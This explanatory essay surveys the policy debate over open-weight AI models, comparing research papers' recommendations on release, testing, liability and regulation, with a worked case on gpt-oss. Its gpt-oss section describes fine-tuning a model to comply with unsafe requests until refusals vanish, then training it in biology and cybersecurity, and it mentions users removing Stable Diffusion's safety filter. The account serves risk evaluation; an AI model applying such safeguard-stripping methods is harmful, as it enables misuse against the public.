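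Large companies also control much of the distribution. According to Kitson, customers can get Muse Spark Open through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, Hugging Face, and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company in which Meta has invested heavily. A customer who rents computing power from Google or Amazon to run the model pays one of Meta's largest competitors, even though the weights are free. This closely matches what Widder and colleagues described in 2023.

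The papers' point about hardware has weakened a little for people who only want to run a model. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer. Only 42 billion of the model's 816 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs much less calculation than its size suggests. It still needs about 408 gigabytes of memory, even at half a byte per parameter. A small business could run such a model without a cloud company, though it could not serve millions of customers that way.

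Competition with China has also changed Meta's argument. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked in August for lower US barriers to open models so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones. According to Kitson, Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States, expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and would welcome foreign adoption of its core principles. This assumes that the original developer keeps some influence over everyone who builds on its model, as Seger and colleagues and Widder and colleagues both argued. If publication gave control away, the model's country of origin would matter much less.

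### Safety as a cover, openness as a strategy

Each side in this debate suspects the other of serving commercial interests. Eiras and colleagues think that closed developers exaggerate the dangers of open models, and Widder and colleagues give an example of how this could benefit a developer. In May 2023, OpenAI opposed burdensome licences and audits for models no more capable than those of the time, including its own GPT-4, but wanted regulation for much more capable ones. Such rules would have exempted GPT-4 and made it harder for competitors to build something better. They would also have been sensible if only the more capable models were dangerous, so the proposal doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive.

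Others suspect instead that companies publish models to get other people's work for free. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", because outsiders were improving a model whose design Meta already used. Widder and colleagues trace this strategy to ordinary software. IBM invested $1 billion in Linux in 1999, partly to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android as open source in 2007, and developers made it more valuable by writing apps for it. Seger and colleagues agree that AI companies benefit from outsiders' work on their open models, and add that open-source communities give the original developer recruits who already know its tools.

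Openness can also help a company avoid regulation. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google, Microsoft's GitHub and an industry group representing IBM and Oracle warned that the law would harm open-source AI. Widder and colleagues found this odd, because the law would have required documentation and risk assessments, which supporters of openness say they want anyway. They also cite the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that exempting open models could hurt small companies. If the original developer is exempt, the work of complying may fall on whoever adapts its model.

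The final law has such an exemption, but Kitson notes that it does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. According to Constantin, the exemption ends where frontier models begin. A company therefore cannot avoid the strictest rules by publishing the weights of its strongest model.

Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that powerful companies were using claims both for and against openness to influence policy. Companies' positions have changed with their circumstances. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, and Meta, after promising openness, closed its best model. With Llama 3.1, Meta relaxed Llama 2's ban on using the model's outputs to train other language models. In 2026 Zuckerberg went further and defended such training, known as distillation, as part of a general right to learn from whatever one can observe.

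A company's stake in an argument is a reason to check it. A developer that keeps a model closed for safety can let independent testers examine it and publish their findings. A developer that claims to be giving up power can release its training data and commit to publishing later models, even if it becomes the leading developer. Meta has not released the training data for Muse Wonder or committed to publishing later models.

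## What the papers recommended and where they agreed

The papers of 2023 and 2024 gave different advice about whether developers should decide for themselves, as Meta does, which of their models are safe to publish. Their recommendations still overlap a good deal, and most of the remaining dispute is about who has to produce evidence of a model's dangers, and when.

### The GovAI recommendations

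Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations, which they call incomplete and preliminary.

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain very capable models will be too dangerous, at least at first. A developer that finds significant threats, and finds that the benefits do not outweigh them, should consider sharing the model in another way by default. Publication may become safe later, as society builds better defences.
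2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before they decide. The assessment should go further for an open model than for a closed one, because publication is irreversible, and the testers must be able to fine-tune the model.
3. Developers should first ask why they want to publish, and whether an alternative would achieve the same goal with less risk.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for releasing each component of a model, since different combinations of components let people do different things.
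5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

The second recommendation includes advice to keep dangerous abilities out of the model from the start, because users can often remove safeguards easily. For example, users switched off the safety filter in the first Stable Diffusion, so Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions.

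### The Princeton-Stanford recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues address four groups: developers, researchers, policymakers and competition regulators.

People expect the developer of a closed model to make it safe, but nobody has settled how to divide the safety work on an open model between the original developer and the company that adapts it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which measures they have taken and which they leave to others. Companies choosing a model should check which measures its developer has taken, because otherwise each side may assume the other has done the work.

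"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that researchers study marginal risk using realistic threats, and that governments fund this research and keep it independent of the developers. If the research reduces the uncertainty and shows a marginal risk large enough to worry about, policymakers can consider further intervention. The paper's example is "hardening downstream attack surfaces", which means protecting the things an attacker would target, and it does not mention stopping a release.

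Kapoor and colleagues call the economic benefits of open models largely undocumented and recommend that competition regulators measure them. Some of the expected benefits may never appear if customers choose a model for its quality rather than its openness. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same standard of evidence to arguments for and against openness.

### The Oxford recommendations

The conference paper by Eiras and colleagues sets five priorities for developers. They should publish their training and evaluation data, test new models before release, and audit the security of models meant for critical uses such as mental health care. They should also compare each model with its nearest closed competitor and study its wider effects on society. Eiras and colleagues insist that publishing a model must be voluntary, but they do not say whether the safety testing should be.

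In the longer version, Eiras and colleagues want testing, documentation and the other good practices to stay voluntary, because regulation and legal uncertainty could suppress a fragile open-source community. They favour laws against the improper use of AI and oppose restrictions on developing open models. They would not hold a developer liable when someone else misuses its model, unless the model as developed encourages misuse or the developer could reasonably have known or suspected that the data it obtained or the model it built was illegal.

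Eiras and colleagues accept that some harm can't be prevented and want society to support the victims, but they don't say who would pay. If the developer is exempt and the police never find the criminal, the cost falls on the victim or the taxpayer.

Even the longer version advises researchers who build AI tools specialised for biology to limit access to them where possible. Eiras and colleagues therefore also support some restrictions, but they base them on a model's purpose instead of its general ability. That distinction will be harder to maintain if general AI agents learn to run the specialised tools.

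Eiras and colleagues disclose that Meta paid for travel and organised the workshop where work on the longer version began. They state that Meta had no editorial input.

### The answers side by side

| Question | Seger and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Eiras and colleagues, conference paper | Eiras and colleagues, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were existing models acceptable to open? | Yes, so far as anyone knew; they call no existing model too risky | No overall verdict | Yes | Yes |
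| Must developers assess risk before release? | Yes, and governments should enforce it where stakes are high | Silent; they ask researchers to study the risk | They should test new models | They should where practical, but voluntarily |
| Should tests include versions fine-tuned for misuse? | Yes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who is liable for misuse? | Possibly the developer, for harm it could have foreseen or avoided with due care | No rule proposed; they warn that open developers could not meet strict duties | Silent | Not the developer, with the exceptions above |
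| When may governments restrict release? | When the stakes are high enough | Silent on release; further intervention only after research shows significant marginal risk | Silent on conditions; they warn that tighter regulation endangers open models | They should regulate misuse and leave development alone |

Oddly, Kapoor and colleagues make no recommendation in the second row. They designed a test that developers could run before publishing a model, but they never ask developers to run it.

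Only Seger and colleagues recommend testing versions of a model that someone has altered to do harm. This is probably the most useful recommendation in the four papers, because published models are easy to fine-tune.

### Points of agreement

Seger and colleagues, like both Oxford papers, held that openness had so far done more good than harm. Kapoor and colleagues came close to this view, describing significant benefits from openness and considerable harm from image generators, but they did not weigh one against the other.

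All the groups recognise that developers can choose a level of access between fully open and fully closed. They also agree that releasing the weights alone does not secure the benefits people hope for, because users need computing power and skill, and some research requires the training data.

The groups also agree that the evidence was poor. Kapoor and colleagues make this their main finding about risk. In the conference paper, Eiras and colleagues warn that tests of AI systems give only a partial picture, because the technology changes quickly and outside researchers see little of how industry uses it. Seger and colleagues want more research on the costs and legal feasibility of the policies they list.

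Two of the papers also favored building safety into a model over adding it later, though this agreement has had less attention. Seger and colleagues thought it better to keep a dangerous ability out of a model than to guard it with a filter. Eiras and colleagues hoped that open training data would help developers make models safe from the start of training instead of correcting them afterwards. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments of 2025 tested much the same idea by removing documents on biology from the training data.

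### Who has to prove what

Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. The GovAI paper by Seger and colleagues clearly gives the first duty to developers, who must investigate a model before publishing it, but is less clear about the second. It recommends that developers withhold a model if they *find* risks that outweigh the benefits, but not what they should do if the assessment is inconclusive. Read literally, the paper does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe.

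Kapoor and colleagues assign the first duty to independent researchers and the second to anyone who wants governments to intervene. In the longer Oxford paper, Eiras and colleagues do not specify any evidence that would justify restricting the development of open models.

All the groups would let a developer publish a model if tests clearly showed that it added no danger. If tests clearly showed that it would let beginners make a weapon for the first time, Seger and colleagues would withhold it, and Kapoor and colleagues would accept that governments could consider acting. The difference matters most when the results are unclear, as they have been for biological weapons. A government that followed Seger and colleagues would at least have required the developer to run the tests before publication, while one that followed Kapoor and colleagues would fund more research, perhaps while people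 were already downloading the model.

One good argument for the second approach is that no test can rule out every misuse, so a developer that had to prove a model safe could never publish it. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an essay that accompanied a Stanford policy brief, supports investment in early warnings of risk. Until such evidence exists, it recommends that policymakers be careful about rules that reduce the benefits of open models without reducing the harm.

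The best argument for the GovAI approach is that a developer who waits can still publish a model later but cannot take it back once it is published. Demands for more evidence can also be used to prevent any decision. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by 18 experts, warn that people with an interest in delay could exploit the known limits of AI testing. They say this tactic has been a major barrier to regulating tobacco, toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases.

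The approach of Kapoor and colleagues also has a practical problem. Independent researchers can study an unpublished model only if its developer gives them access. If nobody requires the developer to produce evidence about its next model, there may be none until after the release. This is a reason to make the developer responsible for investigating, but it doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough to stop a release.

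### Rules that burden open developers more

In December 2023, ten researchers, most of them at Stanford, published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), a brief on how regulation might affect open models. They argued that a rule applying equally to open and closed models can still burden open developers much more. Open developers have little control over what people do with their models, and they tend to have less money than the largest AI companies, most of which keep their models closed.

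Their first example is liability for misuse. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a law that might make developers liable for harm their models cause. Developers of closed models can monitor for misuse and block it, and some had already promised to cover copyright claims against their customers. The developer of an open model might be liable for a modified version it had never seen.

Watermarking raises a similar problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows a machine produced a text or image, and policies in the United States, Canada, China and the G7 encouraged watermarking or similar measures. The methods for marking text stopped working after fine-tuning, and they required users to follow certain steps, which an open developer cannot enforce. Bommasani and colleagues thought marking trustworthy content might work better, because only honest people would need to take part.

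Copyright law can penalize developers for being open about their training data. People sued Stability AI over its use of LAION, a public collection of images that allegedly included their work. A developer that trained on the same images without disclosing it would be harder to sue. Bommasani and colleagues call this a perverse incentive and suggest that requiring developers to disclose training data may help in some cases, so they do not oppose all regulation.

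Their case against licensing is weaker. They list it among the policies likely to disproportionately harm open developers, but argue only that it would be ineffective. The licensing proposals covered models that take a great deal of computing power to train, while the image generators behind most of the documented harm take far less. This is a sound objection to licensing as a remedy for fake sexual images, but it does not address Seger and colleagues' reason for considering licences, which was that a few very large models might help people make weapons.

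Bommasani and colleagues also warn against rules that apply only when a developer publishes weights, because a hostile group could use open data and code to train a comparable model. This is realistic for small models, but most groups could not afford to train the largest ones.

An unequal burden can still be justified. Open developers find these rules hard to follow because they cannot monitor or withdraw their models once released, and Seger and colleagues consider open release riskier for the same reason. A better question is whether a rule would reduce harm. A watermarking duty that open developers cannot fulfil would achieve very little, but they can fulfil a duty to test a model before release because they fully control the weights until they publish them.

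The brief's position changed little over the following year. *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a version published in *Science* in October 2024, repeated that policies may disproportionately damage open models even without mentioning them.

### The GovAI case for liability and regulation

Seger and colleagues expected that some developers would not assess their models properly unless the law gave them a reason to. They pointed out that existing law gives several, because courts can hold a company liable for negligence, a defective design or an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence can include failing to guard against a foreseeable crime by someone else.

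As an example, they cite a New York case, *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, in which a federal court held that gun makers had a duty to take reasonable steps to keep their products from likely criminals. But in 2001, in the same litigation, New York's highest court decided that the gun makers did not owe the victims that duty, which weakens the example. AI developers could make a similar defence.

Liability would reward developers for taking care, which Seger and colleagues say can include testing thoroughly, doing fewer risky things and keeping the ability to limit harm after release. A developer that publishes its weights cannot keep that ability, so Seger and colleagues' standard would favour closed models, much as Bommasani and colleagues feared.

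The disagreement with the longer Oxford paper is about careless developers. If a developer publishes a powerful model without testing it and a criminal then uses the model in a predictable way, Seger and colleagues think a court might hold the developer liable, while Eiras and colleagues would exempt it. Both groups would presumably hold a developer responsible if it built a model to encourage crime.

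Seger and colleagues do not think liability is enough. It is flexible and usually costs companies less than regulation, but a victim may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm, particularly when a criminal acted in between. Liability also takes effect only after the harm, so regulation is the only way to make a developer comply before it publishes. Governments could require risk assessments, reports of dangerous abilities and access for official auditors, and could set the conditions for open release. They could enforce these rules with licences before release or fines afterwards.

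The GovAI paper presents these measures as options and does not recommend a particular mix. It also concedes that regulation raises costs, that the industry may capture its regulator, and that companies may use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. The paper recommends that governments enforce safety measures, but it does not call for licensing every open model.

### A worked case: gpt-oss

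OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how the advice can work in practice. Before publishing the weights, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that attackers would have technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, and could retrain a finished model but not build one as good from scratch. To simulate such an attack, they trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline.

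Wallace and colleagues then trained the model in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering expert questions and to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on school- and university-level hacking competitions and kept professional-level competitions and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

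They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. That version represented the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
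| Finding faults in published laboratory methods | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests with SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory methods. Across biology and cybersecurity together, it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. A model reaches that level in biology when it can give beginners enough help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and their findings contributed to the decision to release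 it.

The comparison with open models probably overstates the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models to cause harm or give them the same tools. But the study as a whole may understate the danger, since a published model stays available to people who find better methods later. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real task, and none measured what a person could do in a laboratory.

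Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training seems to work better when the filter is strict. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, did no better on biology. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a much larger effect, probably because it removed the relevant documents, whereas a model trained on half of a large collection can still learn most of what is in it.

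The steps of the study follow different papers:

- Seger and colleagues and the conference paper by Eiras and colleagues had both asked developers to test models before release.
- Only Seger and colleagues had asked them to test versions fine-tuned for misuse.
- The comparison with models people could already use is the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.
- Seger and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation, and Eiras and colleagues had recommended third-party testing.
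- OpenAI then made the decision under its own policy. The longer Oxford paper would leave it there, while Seger and colleagues wanted governments to be able to enforce the assessment.

Other developers rarely reported tests after harmful fine-tuning in 2025, as Casper and colleagues found.

The case does not settle the dispute over the burden of proof, because all the groups could have accepted the release. A harder case would be a model that exceeded OpenAI's danger threshold when an equally dangerous open model was already available. A developer that considered only the small marginal risk could publish the model, but one that considered the substantial total risk would probably withhold it.

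### Later convergence

Some people behind the papers had come closer to agreement by July 2024. Elizabeth Seger signed the statement by Bateman and colleagues, as did Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who had both co-written the Princeton-Stanford paper. The statement came out of a meeting in Italy that April. Other signatories included staff of Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face. They signed as individuals and made no commitments for their employers.

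The signatories agreed that open and closed models would both continue to exist and both had legitimate uses. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed, but they called this judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall impact. For some future models, and perhaps a small number of existing ones, they recommended "precautionary friction", meaning staged release or controlled access before full publication.

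The statement's recommendations overlap with those of both sides. It bases release decisions on marginal risks and benefits, consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' position, and calls for more rigorous testing before release as models become more capable, as Seger and colleagues had asked. The signatories also observed that people with the same evidence may decide differently because they tolerate different amounts of risk. They asked decision-makers to apply consistent standards and explain their reasons publicly.

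They could not agree on who that should be. They wanted others to explore ideas including compulsory insurance and an independent foundation that would set release standards. An insurer would have a financial reason to examine a risky model before agreeing to cover its developer. But insurance might cost an open developer more, for the same reasons as liability.

Bommasani's later work accepts a broader range of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which he helped write for the state's governor in June 2025, held that policymakers should consider simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already happened. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Its view of evidence is compatible with the Princeton-Stanford paper, whose test included forecasts, but it weakens the argument that governments must wait for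 a record of real attacks.

By 2026, marginal risk was a common starting point, though often with a warning that risk can accumulate, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Seger and Bommasani had also worked together on the review by Casper and colleagues.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 draws on both sides by combining the tests of harmful fine-tuning that Seger and colleagues recommended with a comparison to existing models. Its red lines override that comparison. Z.ai, which develops open models, helped write the framework, so at least one company with an interest in publishing weights has accepted that some models should stay closed for a time.

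However, the framework is guidance, and developers apply it to their own models. Eiras and colleagues would be satisfied with that. Seger and colleagues wanted a government to be able to intervene when a developer ignores its own assessment. Neither the 2024 statement nor the 2026 framework gives anyone that power.
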